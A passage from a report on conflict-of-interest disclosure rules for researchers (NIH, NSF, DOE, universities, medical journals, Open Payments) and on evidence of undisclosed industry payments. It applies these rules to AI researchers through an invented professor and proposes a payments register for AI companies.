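A companion audit checked whether institutions had posted their policies online, one of the easiest duties in the regulation. Of 1,875 funded institutions, 54% had not posted theirs in 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH must do more to safeguard research, OIG says*. Some may have had no website, in which case they could lawfully supply the policy on request. In 2020, NIH responded by requiring institutions to submit their policies to it directly, and warned that it might delay grants to those that did not.

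The HHS Office of Inspector General then surveyed 773 institutions about foreign interests and support, and 617 replied between October 2020 and January 2021. More than two-thirds failed to meet at least one disclosure requirement. They often did not require researchers to disclose shares in unlisted foreign companies, which the regulation says must be disclosed whatever their value. One in ten did not carry out the required reviews of whether foreign financial interests were conflicts.

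The two-thirds figure overstates how many institutions broke the conflict-of-interest regulation, because it includes failures under the separate policy on other support. But the institutions reported on their own practices, and the 156 that did not reply may have been no better.

Neither the 2019 review of NIH's oversight nor this survey compared researchers' reports with what companies had paid them. In the survey, 79% of institutions said they took some steps to verify what researchers reported or to look for interests they had left out. These checks are limited because a university can find a consultancy on a company's website but usually cannot see who holds options in a start-up.

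## What universities ask AI researchers to report

NIH does not fund most machine learning research in the United States, so the regulation just described does not apply to it. A professor who tests chatbots is more likely to have a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, or money from a company or charity. NSF has its own conflict-of-interest rules, which are looser than NIH's. If a company or charity pays, the university decides what the professor must report.

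### The National Science Foundation's rules

*Chapter IX* of NSF's grants manual, which covers recipients' duties, requires every organisation that receives its grants and has more than fifty employees to have and enforce a written policy on conflicts of interest. Investigators report their significant financial interests, and those of a spouse and dependent children, to an official at their institution before it submits the proposal. They update the report every year or whenever they acquire a new interest.

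Payments count if they exceed $10,000 over twelve months. Shares count if they are worth more than $10,000 or make up more than 5% of a company. Payments and shares are assessed separately, as they were under NIH's 1995 rule. NIH now adds fees and listed shares together and sets the threshold at $5,000.

NIH and NSF rules differ more for start-ups. If Hanna Weiss, the invented professor from earlier sections, holds 500 options in the unlisted company Heron AI, NIH requires her to report them whatever they are worth. NSF requires it only if they give her more than 5% of the company or if a reasonable estimate of their value, which someone has to make because the options aren't traded, exceeds $10,000.

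NSF also leaves the first judgment of relevance to the researcher. Researchers funded by NIH report every interest related to their university work, and an official then decides which ones relate to the project. Those funded by NSF report only interests that the project would reasonably appear to affect, or interests in companies whose finances it might affect. An official therefore never sees a consultancy that an NSF-funded researcher considers irrelevant.

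NSF also exempts fees for lectures, teaching and advisory committees if a public or non-profit body pays them. This exemption matters in AI safety, where non-profits fund much of the work. Weiss could receive $20,000 a year for advising a non-profit institute and report none of it, even if an AI company supplied most of the institute's budget.

Since January 2023, NSF's definition has also included "venture or other capital financing". The University of Oregon's *Financial Conflict of Interest Agency Regulations*, a guide for its researchers, warns that professors who own part of a private company may have to give details of its investors. If a professor founds an AI start-up, its investors may include the companies whose models the professor studies.

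The official who reviews the reports applies the same test as under the NIH regulation and can choose from much the same remedies. NIH requires a management plan for every conflict, but NSF lets the official approve the research without conditions. The official must first find that conditions would be ineffective or inequitable, and that the benefits to science, technology transfer or public welfare outweigh the possible harm.

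The university notifies NSF's lawyers of a conflict only if it cannot manage the conflict satisfactorily or lets the research go ahead without conditions. The lawyers then read the university's policy, ask what it plans to do and ask it to confirm when it has done so. All other disclosures stay in the university's files, which it must keep for at least three years after the award ends. NSF does not require the university to publish anything or answer questions from the public. If the university's only condition were that Weiss mention her job in her papers, it would not notify NSF of the conflict.

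Universities and researchers did not want disclosures to go to NSF. When the policy was under discussion, NSF (1994) recorded fears that disclosure to the agency would discourage collaboration with industry and deter people from applying for grants. Some commenters proposed that universities certify their own compliance and that NSF periodically inspect their records. The certification published by NSF (1995) follows the first part of that proposal. A university official certifies that the university has a policy and that, to the best of their knowledge, researchers have made the required disclosures.

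### The changes of 2026

NSF is rewriting its grants manual, but the changes so far barely affect its rules on commercial ties. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) revised sixteen parts of the manual and left the section on conflicts of interest unchanged. In June 2026 the agency published a draft *Guidance on Financial Assistance* to replace the manual. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, summarised the draft's main changes, and the University of California (2026) sent NSF long and mostly critical comments on it. Neither mentions a new threshold or a new reviewer for financial interests. Both covered only selected changes, so the draft could contain smaller edits to the rules on conflicts of interest.

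The one added disclosure would require a university to identify anyone who worked on a proposal, or will work on the project, and who was employed by NSF in the previous two years. The idea comes from the government-wide grants rule proposed by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB (2026) describes the disclosure as informational and says a former job at the agency is not in itself a conflict. The University of California complained that "worked on" could cover a clerk who formatted the budget.

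The form covers ties to the funder, so it would list a researcher who left NSF eighteen months ago but not one who left OpenAI at the same time. The former OpenAI employee would also have no financial interest to report, unless the company had paid them more than $10,000 in the past year or they had kept enough shares to require disclosure.

NSF (2026) promised one more comment period of 30 days and hoped to issue the guidance in the early to middle part of the fiscal year that began in October. Congress's temporary block on OMB's rule may not delay NSF's version. A director at COGR, an association that represents research universities on federal grant rules, said in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* (Zhang, 2026) that NSF could go ahead regardless.

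The Department of Energy, which runs several of the country's largest supercomputers and funds university research, has gone much further. Its new rules took effect on August 17, but existing awards keep their old terms until the department amends them (Department of Energy, 2026). According to the University of Oregon, researchers now have 15 days to report a new interest, and the university must manage even apparent conflicts, where a reasonable outsider might see a conflict that doesn't exist.

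| | NIH | NSF | Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a new interest | 30 days | When it arises, or at the yearly update | 15 days |
| Sponsored travel | Reported, with no minimum | No separate rule | Reported, with no minimum |
| Merely apparent conflicts | Not covered | Not covered | University must manage them |
| What the agency learns | Every conflict, with the plan | Conflicts left unmanaged or without conditions | In the proposal, conflicts the university cannot manage and any with a foreign entity |

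A professor with grants from all three funders would have three sets of duties for the same consultancy. Many universities therefore collect everything on one form and sort it afterwards.

### Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Oxford

University policies on outside work apply regardless of who funds the research, which makes them the only rules that cover a laboratory funded entirely by companies. They were originally meant to stop professors from neglecting their jobs, so they require at least as much detail about time spent on outside work as about money.

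| University | Regular report | Who receives it | Usual limit on outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Yearly, with approval in advance for some roles | Department chair | 39 days in the academic year |
| Stanford | Yearly, and when circumstances change | Dean's office of the school | 13 days a quarter |
| MIT | Yearly | Department head | About one day a week |
| Oxford | When a conflict arises, with approval in advance for outside posts | Head of department | 30 days a year |

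The three American limits are all roughly one day a week during term. Weiss's job at the chatbot company Marlowe AI would just fit within them, but would exceed Oxford's allowance by several weeks. A department head may approve the days without considering whether the employer's product is also the subject of the professor's research. A separate report on research interests covers that question.

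Berkeley's thresholds for that second report depend on the funder. The University of California's policy for NSF and NASA awards, *Disclosure of Financial Interests and Management of Conflicts of Interest*, counts income above $10,000 from a single business. It defines income to include salary, fees, dividends and loans.

These requirements mostly do not apply to students. The yearly reports are for faculty. Under the NSF rules, a doctoral student is an investigator only if the proposal identifies the student and the student is responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of the work. NIH applies a similar test of responsibility but does not require the person to appear in the proposal. Weiss's student Daniel Osei could therefore design half of her experiments, spend the summer as an intern at Marlowe AI and never fill in a disclosure form. The University of California does require professors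 to get approval before they involve students in their own outside businesses, but that rule is meant to protect students from their supervisors and does not inform readers about students' conflicts of interest.

The reports are usually confidential. Outsiders can ask for the conflicts that a university has found in NIH-funded projects, but Stanford, MIT and Oxford do not otherwise routinely publish what their researchers declare. There are decent reasons for this, since the reports contain salaries, shareholdings and spouses' financial interests, and researchers may tell an official things they would not tell a newspaper. But it also means that outsiders cannot check whether the official asked hard questions.

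### California's public form

California's ethics agency, the Fair Political Practices Commission, requires principal investigators at the state's public universities to file a statement called Form 700-U before the university accepts research money from a private sponsor, and again when the sponsor renews the funding. On it, they report any investment of $2,000 or more in the sponsor, any position they hold there, any travel it paid for, and any income of $500 or more or gifts of $50 or more they received from it in the past year. Anyone can request a copy of a completed form.

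These thresholds are far lower than the federal ones, and the form is public, so as written this is the strongest rule described in this section. But it covers only the principal investigator, and only ties to the project's sponsor, so a professor whose study is funded by one AI company need not report shares in its main rival. The rule also exempts many non-profit sponsors, and it does not apply to Stanford because Stanford is a private university.

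The form also settles part of the dispute between Cailin O'Connor and Patrick Lin over whether California professors must disclose privately funded travel. Some must, as O'Connor said, but Lin was right that the duty depends on their particular roles and grants. A philosopher with no outside research funding would not file a Form 700-U for a free trip to a conference.

### Gifts and contracts

A company can pay for research under a contract or by making a gift. A sponsored research contract sets out the work, the budget and what the company will receive, which may include reports, rights to inventions or a chance to read papers before submission. The university's research office negotiates the contract and usually checks for conflicts at the same time. A gift comes with no promised results, though the donor may say what the money is for. The fundraising office normally handles gifts.

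Universities tend to examine gifts less because a gift gives the donor no formal control. But a laboratory that pays three doctoral students from a company's donation has good reason to keep the company happy, even if no contract requires it, because it may want another donation. The Department of Energy now recognises this to some extent by requiring its researchers to list gifts that support or relate to their professional research, even when the gifts have no conditions attached. The University of Oregon describes this requirement as a difference from other agencies' rules.

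Suppose Weiss runs a safety laboratory at a University of California campus. Marlowe AI pays her $60,000 a year and now offers her laboratory a gift of $400,000. The company's offer letter asks for quarterly briefings on unpublished results. The campus replies that briefings are a service in return, so the money would have to come under a contract. Marlowe AI drops the request and restricts the gift to Weiss's research on medical chatbots.

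Weiss must file Form 700-U, even though there is no contract, because the donor named her research. She would not have had to file it if Marlowe AI had given the same sum to the computer science department without restriction and the chair had then passed it on to her. On the form, she reports her job and marks her income as between $10,001 and $100,000. A journalist who requested the form would learn the most important fact, that the donor also pays the head of the laboratory, but not where in that range her income falls.

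Because of her answer, a campus committee reviews the gift before the university accepts the money. The committee could recommend refusal, but more probably it would accept the gift on conditions that do not appear on her form, for instance that a colleague controls the spending, that Weiss takes no part in scoring Marlowe AI's chatbot, and that the laboratory's papers mention both the gift and her job.

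The following year Weiss wins an NSF grant to compare Marlowe AI's chatbot with a competitor's. Her $60,000 is well over the threshold, so she reports it and an official reviews the conflict again. The $400,000 gift doesn't count in the formal test because it went to her laboratory, though a sensible official who knew of it would consider it anyway. If the official imposes conditions that manage the conflict, NSF receives no report of it. No one has asked Osei, whose stipend comes from the gift, to disclose anything.

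### When the university holds the stake

A university has an institutional conflict of interest when it, or an official acting for it, has an interest that could affect its decisions about research. The interest may be shares in a company that began on campus, royalties from a patent, or the hope of keeping a large donor. Stanford owned the patent on Google's original method for ranking web pages, took shares in the company as payment for the licence, and sold them in 2005 for $336 million. IBM agreed in 2017 to put $240 million over ten years into a joint AI laboratory with MIT.

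Nothing suggests that either arrangement distorted a study. But an MIT professor who found a serious fault in an IBM product could still wonder how the administration would react, even with no personal tie to the company to disclose.

Rules for individuals cannot handle a university's own conflicts of interest, because they rely on the university to be neutral. The usual safeguard is to separate the people who manage investments from those who oversee research. In their 2009 report on medicine, the National Academies went further and recommended a committee of the university's governing board with at least one member from outside the institution. NSF's rules cover only investigators' interests. The Department of Energy's new regulations include requirements on organisational conflicts, according to *DOE Finalizes New Conflict of Interest and Commitment Policy Requirements*, a notice from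 CITI Program, a company that trains research staff.

### Foreign ties

American universities now collect much of their disclosure information under research-security rules, which are meant to stop foreign governments from secretly directing federally funded research or obtaining its results. Researchers must report foreign appointments, participation in talent-recruitment programmes and laboratories abroad. These disclosures help agencies decide whether to fund a researcher, whereas commercial disclosures help people judge whether a finding is reliable. Researchers who hide foreign ties they are required to report can be prosecuted.

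The two sets of rules are easy to confuse because they use some of the same forms, but one is much stricter than the other. Universities with NSF awards must report each year any support worth $50,000 or more from a source associated with a "foreign country of concern", such as China or Russia. An AI company in California could give a university laboratory $5 million without triggering that report. A university that discovers that a lead investigator left current support or an in-kind contribution out of a proposal must tell NSF within 30 days, but no such deadline applies to a consultancy that an investigator failed to mention.

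That duty to list current support covers American as well as foreign sources, so NSF may learn about computing donated by an American company. As at NIH, though, the list is not meant to help anyone judge whether a donor might influence the findings.

Agencies also look harder for undeclared foreign ties. The draft guidance would let NSF use analytical tools to find them, and the University of California has asked for a human to review any match before it counts against a researcher. However, GAO's *Research Security*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, found that NIH still relies heavily on what researchers and institutions report about themselves. Outside the required checks before an award, NIH generally does not verify those reports unless someone makes an allegation. From 2017 to 2025 it received 697 allegations of foreign interference and found disclosure violations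 in 264 of them, or 38%. Because these cases came to light through allegations, they don't show how many violations NIH missed. Disclosure of foreign ties is imperfect even though a violation may end a researcher's career, so there is little reason to expect disclosure of consulting fees to work better.

### Counting from public CVs

Universities keep their reports private, so the share of the field that has taken company money has to be estimated from other sources. The best-known attempt is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They searched the CVs and websites of computer science research faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding or employment from any of fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Huawei and OpenAI.

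Abdalla and Abdalla could establish funding sources for 148 people. Of these, 77 (52%) had received money directly from one of the companies as faculty. The number rose to 125 (84%) when support during graduate school and past employment were included. Among the 33 professors with known funding who had published on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, 19 (58%) had direct funding and 32 (97%) had a financial tie at some point in their careers.

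People tend to repeat the last figure, but it does not distinguish a summer internship ten years ago from a current grant or reflect the amounts involved. The apparent difference between ethics researchers and the rest is also very small in absolute terms, since two fewer funded professors would have brought 58% down to 52%.

The missing CVs are a bigger problem. The 77 professors with direct funding were 52% of those whose sources could be traced. Among all the faculty examined, the true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the untraced professors had company money, to about 73%, if all of them did. People list prizes and fellowships on a CV out of pride, but few list consulting fees, so the count could be too low even for professors who seemed to have disclosed everything. The 52% figure could also be too high for the faculty as a whole, if the professors who listed no grants had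 none.

The count also predates ChatGPT and the expansion of AI companies that followed. Later studies have tended to start from papers, as Trišović and Sivaloganathan did with more than 100,000. Software can collect the acknowledgements, which makes these studies far larger, but acknowledgements only record who supported a paper and omit what its authors earn from outside work. A dean's office at any of the four universities could probably quickly produce a better figure for its own faculty.

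## Medical journals and public registers of payments

Medicine has two sources of information, independent of universities, about researchers' financial ties. Leading journals require authors to complete a detailed disclosure form, and federal law requires drug and device companies to report what they pay American doctors. Researchers who compared the two found that authors often leave payments off the form.

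### The journals' form

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors and representatives of related organisations, has published common rules for authors since 1978. According to its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, member journals require authors to use the ICMJE disclosure form, and the committee encourages other journals to adopt the form.

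The form, which ICMJE last updated in February 2021, has thirteen questions. The first covers all support for the manuscript since the authors began planning the work, however long ago that was. It includes study materials and help with writing as well as money. The other twelve cover the previous 36 months:

- grants and contracts
- royalties and licences
- consulting fees
- fees for lectures, writing and educational events
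- payment for expert testimony
- travel support
- patents, including planned ones
- seats on safety monitoring or advisory boards
- leadership roles in other organisations, paid or unpaid
- shares and stock options
- equipment, materials, drugs, gifts and other services
- any other interest, financial or not

For each question, the author must either name the organisations involved or mark "none". Unlike a missing NeurIPS statement, a "none" next to consulting fees is a specific claim that someone could prove false.

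Authors must declare ties to any organisation whose interests the paper may affect. In ICMJE's example, a researcher who writes a paper on how common high blood pressure is should declare ties to every maker of blood pressure drugs, even if the paper mentions none of them. By the same logic, Hanna Weiss, the invented professor who studies chatbots' medical advice, would declare ties to any company that makes chatbots, whether or not she tested its product.

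An earlier version of the form had "potential conflicts of interest" in its title. The committee's editorial, *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals* (2020), explained that this wording could imply wrongdoing. It also said that authors should no longer have to decide what might count as a conflict, so the current form gives them a checklist. The first common form, which the editors introduced in 2009 in *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*, also covered the finances of spouses and young children. The current form has no separate question about relatives, so Weiss's co-author Tomás Vidal would mention his wife's job at an AI company only if he thought of it when he reached the last item. The form also doesn't require authors to state amounts.

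The journals' rules on sponsors cover much the same topics as the statement that FAccT required in 2023 and then dropped. Authors should describe each sponsor's role in designing the study, collecting, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing the report, or state that the sponsor had no role. They should also describe any restrictions on submitting the report and explain what access they had to the data. Editors may ask to see the authors' agreements with a sponsor in confidence, so they could learn that a company had the right to read a draft even if the authors had not mentioned it.

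The committee strengthened its rules on data in January 2026. ICMJE (2026) now recommends that all authors be able to review the data behind their results, and that contracts with sponsors guarantee this. When academics work with people from outside academia, at least one academic should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) treats deliberate failure to disclose as misconduct, but it cannot punish anyone. Its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) acknowledges that it has no authority to monitor or enforce their use at other journals. Completed forms go to each journal, not to the ICMJE. Practice has also lagged behind the rules. According to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), only some journals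 at the time required a description of the sponsor's role.

### Reports by the companies that pay

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of the largest federal health insurance programmes, runs a public register called Open Payments. Drug and device companies must report to the register what they give to doctors, teaching hospitals and some other health professionals, such as nurse practitioners. They must also report any ownership stakes that doctors or their immediate families hold in the companies.

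For 2026, CMS's *Data Collection* sets the reporting thresholds for companies at $13.82 for a single payment and $138.13 for a year's total. Once the total exceeds $138.13, a company must report even the smallest payments. By comparison, NIH-funded researchers must tell their universities about most payments only above $5,000.

The Open Payments data for 2025 contain 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion. According to PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data*, a notice from an association for long-term care professionals, the total includes $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership interests and $3.92 billion in general payments, which include consulting fees, meals and travel.

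Companies collect the records during the calendar year and submit them by the end of the following March. Doctors then have until May 15 to check the entries about themselves and dispute any errors with the company. CMS publishes the data by June 30. CMS says it does not mediate these disputes or comment on which relationships are conflicts of interest.

An author's disclosure depends on their memory, honesty and judgment of which ties are relevant. A company has to report a consulting payment whether or not the doctor considers it relevant to a particular paper, and it can take the amount from its accounts. Anyone can then look up the author in the register and compare the two reports.

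Companies can leave payments out too, and CMS audits few of them. According to CMS's *Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026), it completed four audits, sent nine warning letters and imposed no fines in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly 1,800 companies had reported payments for 2024. CMS also contacted 1,211 companies to encourage accurate reporting, and its efforts led to 2,170 records being corrected or updated.

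The register omits doctors in training, employees of the company that makes the report, and scientists who are not health professionals. Payments also appear late. A fee that a doctor received in January 2025 did not appear until June 2026, by which time a paper could have passed review and been reported in the news.

France and Portugal also require companies by law to disclose payments. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that drug industry associations run the registers in most other countries that have them, and that many of these registers let doctors opt out. In the United Kingdom, companies attribute only an estimated 55% of payments to named individuals. The doctors who opt out may well be those with the most to hide, so a voluntary register is a poor tool for checking authors' statements.

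The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also gets its information from companies. *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (21 CFR part 54, 1998) requires a company that seeks approval for a drug or device to report certain interests of the people who ran its main trials. These include pay that depends on the result, patents on the product, any stake in an unlisted sponsor, more than $50,000 of shares in a listed one, and other payments above $25,000. These thresholds are higher than NIH's, but if an interest raises serious doubts, the FDA can audit the data, ask for another study or disregard the trial, powers that a journal's readers don't have.

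### What authors leave out

In *A cross-sectional examination of conflict-of-interest disclosures of physician-authors*, Baraldi, Picozzo and colleagues (2022) took 31 clinical trial reports published in 2017 from each of two influential medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and looked up the American doctors among the authors in Open Payments. According to The Independent's report on an early version of the study, the 118 doctors had received $7.48 million between 2014 and 2016, and 86 of the 106 who had received anything (81%) had payments that they did not disclose.

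*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* gives more recent figures, from talks at the 2023 and 2024 meetings of a society of gastrointestinal surgeons. Of 683 authors, 165 had received significant payments, and half of those (82) declared nothing. Of those who did declare something, about 45% had also taken money from a company that they left off their disclosure slide. The study presents the 82 as 12% of all authors and concludes that the other 88% disclosed appropriately, but most of that 88% had no significant payments to disclose.

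A similar study, *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, found almost the same proportion. Of 73 authors with significant payments, 37 declared nothing. These 37 had received $93,056 on average, compared with $116,447 for those who disclosed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Small sums were more common in *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, which covered studies of a surgical implant. Among 247 American doctors who had written such studies, 149 had received more than $100 over three years. Of these, 101 stated that they had no conflict and 20 made no statement. But 54 of those who declared nothing had received $1,000 or less.

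*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* found more complete disclosure. It examined papers on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease and counted only payments relevant to each paper. Of the 116 authors with such payments, 89 had disclosed them all.

| Work examined | Authors with payments that counted | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in two leading journals, 2017 | 106 | 86 (81%) left out at least one payment |
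| Talks by gastrointestinal surgeons, 2023 and 2024 | 165 | 82 (50%) declared nothing |
| Talks at a surgical society's annual meeting | 73 | 37 (51%) declared nothing |
| Studies of pelvic mesh | 149 | 121 (81%) declared nothing |
| Studies of drugs for bowel disease | 116 | 27 (23%) left out some or all payments |

The range from 23% to 81% probably depends as much on which payments each study counted as on the authors' honesty. A surgeon breaks no rule by omitting a lunch from a company with no stake in her paper, so a study that counts every lunch will exaggerate the problem. The two surgical studies also excluded more than half of authors, and nobody knows whether the excluded authors disclose more or less. Even so, the undeclared payments at the surgical meeting were often too large to be trivial.

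Authors outside the United States also fail to declare conflicts. Medical Brief describes an Australian study in which a quarter of 323 authors had at least one undeclared conflict. The payments ranged from AU$140 to AU$97,600.

### Sponsored trials and favourable results

These omissions matter mainly if industry money affects findings. The standard review of the evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review pooled papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. It included 75 such papers, covering more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

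| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Results and conclusions agree | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. Industry-sponsored papers were also more likely to draw conclusions that their own results did not support. The evidence on harms is inconclusive because the confidence interval includes large effects in either direction. This limits how far the findings can be applied to AI safety research, which is usually about harms.

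Older figures can look much larger. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a 2003 review, gave an odds ratio of 4.05, but odds ratios exaggerate differences when outcomes are common. With the same starting point of 50 favourable studies in 100, it would mean about 80 favourable industry studies in 100, not four times as many.

Lundh and colleagues then examined whether the quality of the trials could explain the results. Reviewers normally judge a trial's risk of bias from features such as whether it assigned patients to treatments at random, hid the assignments, kept track of patients and reported all its planned outcomes. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry and other studies on these features. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers unaware of who receives which treatment. The flaws that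 reviewers usually check for therefore cannot explain the favourable results, and a careful reader using the standard checklist would not notice anything wrong.

A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found favourable results in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 funded by both industry and other sources (80%). Highly cited trials are a biased sample, since doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work, and this comparison leaves out trials with no industry funding.

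Investigators' personal financial ties seem to matter as well as sponsorship. Rosa Ahn, Salomeh Keyhani and colleagues found that more than half the lead investigators of drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reports that trials whose leaders had such ties were more likely to have positive results, even after the researchers accounted for industry funding.

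### How much of this sponsorship causes

The Cochrane review concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but its comparisons can't prove that sponsorship is the cause. Companies may fund trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, in which case the favourable results could all be true. Or they may test their drugs against weak alternatives, or publish only the successes.

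Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found a way to separate some of these explanations. Among 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, she compared those that tested the same pair of treatments but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. Effexor did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

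In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine with ties to its maker, an average of 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials of paroxetine, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of two points. The 14-point difference between these gaps is the estimated effect of sponsorship for paroxetine against placebo. Across all the treatments, Oostrom found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved.

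Both groups of trials compared the same treatments, so the companies' choice of drug or competitor cannot explain this effect. Oostrom found that companies also choose more effective drugs and weaker competitors, so simpler comparisons mix these choices with the effect of sponsorship. Her estimate could still reflect differences in how sponsors ran the trials or chose the patients. She found little sign of this in data on dosage, trial length, and patients' age, sex and initial illness, but she could not measure every such difference.

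Unpublished trials explained much more of the effect of sponsorship. Oostrom had results from 77 of them, and found that trials were more likely to be published when the sponsored drug had done well. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered in advance, only 23% had results in her data. If each unpublished trial she had found stood for four similar ones, including the missing trials would cut the effect of sponsorship by about half. If every trial in her data stood for four, and the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones, the effect would fall by about 90%. She acknowledges that both figures are rough, because nobody knows what the missing trials found.

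A public record of trials made before they start can reveal the missing trials, which disclosure statements cannot do. From 2005, the committee of medical editors refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship was significantly smaller after that date. Other rules on openness changed at about the same time, so registration may not explain the whole difference. Still, there is better evidence for the editors' registration rule than for their disclosure form.

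Industry sponsorship does not always push results in the company's favour. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies without company money reported larger benefits from statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. Perhaps a company wants cautious results before it pays for expensive human trials, and favourable ones once it has a product to sell. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored animal studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others.

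### A register for AI companies

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for an AI equivalent of Open Payments, in which companies would have to report what they give to researchers. Under Young and colleagues' plan for a public funding record in computing, laboratories and institutions would report instead, and in J.P. Loo's register for philosophers, authors would report for themselves. In medicine, *Getting more light into the dark room of editorial conflicts of interest* (Marušić and Dal-Ré, 2018) mentions calls for public registries of researchers' conflicts, on the ground that funders' policies, including NIH's, do not work in practice.

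Such a register would need a law, since the British figures show that a register is incomplete when recipients can opt out. The law would have to specify which companies must report. Developers of large models are the obvious candidates, but cloud providers and chip makers also support AI research. A company that sells diagnostic AI as a medical device may already have to report its payments to doctors, while one that sells a general chatbot does not.

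Deciding whose payments to report would be harder. American doctors have licences, so a company can tell who they are, but anyone can write a paper on AI, and many researchers share a name. The law could cover staff and doctoral students at universities and independent research institutes. ORCID identification numbers, which many researchers already use, could link them to their papers. The law would still miss independent researchers and probably most people outside the country.

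The register would also need a way to record computing and model access. A company could report cloud credits at the price it charges other customers. Early access to an unreleased model has no price, so the company would have to report the access itself and its dates. The register should list support for a laboratory under both the university and the person who runs the laboratory.

If Hanna Weiss were in such a register, readers could see her $60,000 salary from Marlowe AI, which the NeurIPS statement would not give, and the $80,000 of credits from Tern Cloud. They could also see any options she received from Heron AI, because a start-up knows who holds its options even when a university does not. The register would not show shares she bought on a stock exchange. If it copied the exemption for employees, it would also omit the pay of her co-author Priya Raman, who works full-time for Marlowe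 AI.

Commercial secrecy would be another obstacle. Some researchers test unreleased models under non-disclosure agreements, and companies would probably argue that naming those researchers reveals the companies' plans. A legal duty to report would at least settle what researchers under such agreements may disclose, a question left unanswered in the philosophers' debate.

Open Payments publishes its data once a year, which would be too slow for AI. Quarterly reports would help, although researchers would have less time to correct mistakes before each one is published.

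A register is less certain to change anyone's behaviour. Some American states set up registers of payments to doctors before Open Payments, and *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that doctors there hardly changed how often they prescribed brand-name drugs. The evidence on whether Open Payments has affected the payments themselves is mixed. A register for AI would be easier to justify as a way to catch false or incomplete disclosures than as a way to stop companies from paying researchers.

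## An audit of undisclosed ties in social media research

In medicine, anyone can compare what authors declare with what drug companies report paying them. Technology companies publish no register of such payments, so an outsider has to reconstruct researchers' ties from award lists, old papers and past jobs. In a rough attempt in 2025, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog listed more than a thousand recipients of its open awards or fellowships. But they found only 472 publications in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, in which independent academics acknowledged funding from Meta.

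The gap is weak evidence of nondisclosure, because one figure counts people and the other counts papers. A recipient might write ten papers with Meta's money or none, and the index may have missed some acknowledgements. The list also left out grants that Meta made informally, so the comparison could overstate or understate nondisclosure. To measure disclosure, researchers have to start from particular papers, find out what ties their authors had, and read what the authors declared. The same four researchers did that in an audit they posted in January 2026.

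### How the audit worked

The audit covered 295 articles about social media, written by 1,210 authors and published in leading general-science journals. The auditors looked for funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, employment at those companies, and collaboration with their researchers. They found the ties in public data and kept the sample small so they could verify each one by hand.

They then applied each journal's own time limit, since a tie too old to declare is not evidence of a failure to disclose. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sets the limit at three years in its *Competing Interests* policy. The three years run back from the start of the work, and outsiders rarely know when that was. If a team began a study in January 2022 and published it in January 2025, a grant that ended in mid-2019 would fall within the limit, but an outsider who counted back from publication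 would miss it. Authors must also declare older ties that readers could reasonably think influenced the work.

Public data do not reveal unrestricted gifts, shares, consulting, board seats, unpublished collaborations or jobs that led to no publications. The auditors therefore describe their figures as a conservative lower bound. That is fair for all the ties between these researchers and the industry, but the journals may not have required authors to declare every tie the auditors counted.

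The auditors have not released their data or main code, because readers could use them to identify individual researchers. They describe their statistical models in a supplement. Their caution is understandable in a study that implies that named people broke a rule, but it prevents outsiders from rechecking disputed cases.

### What authors left out

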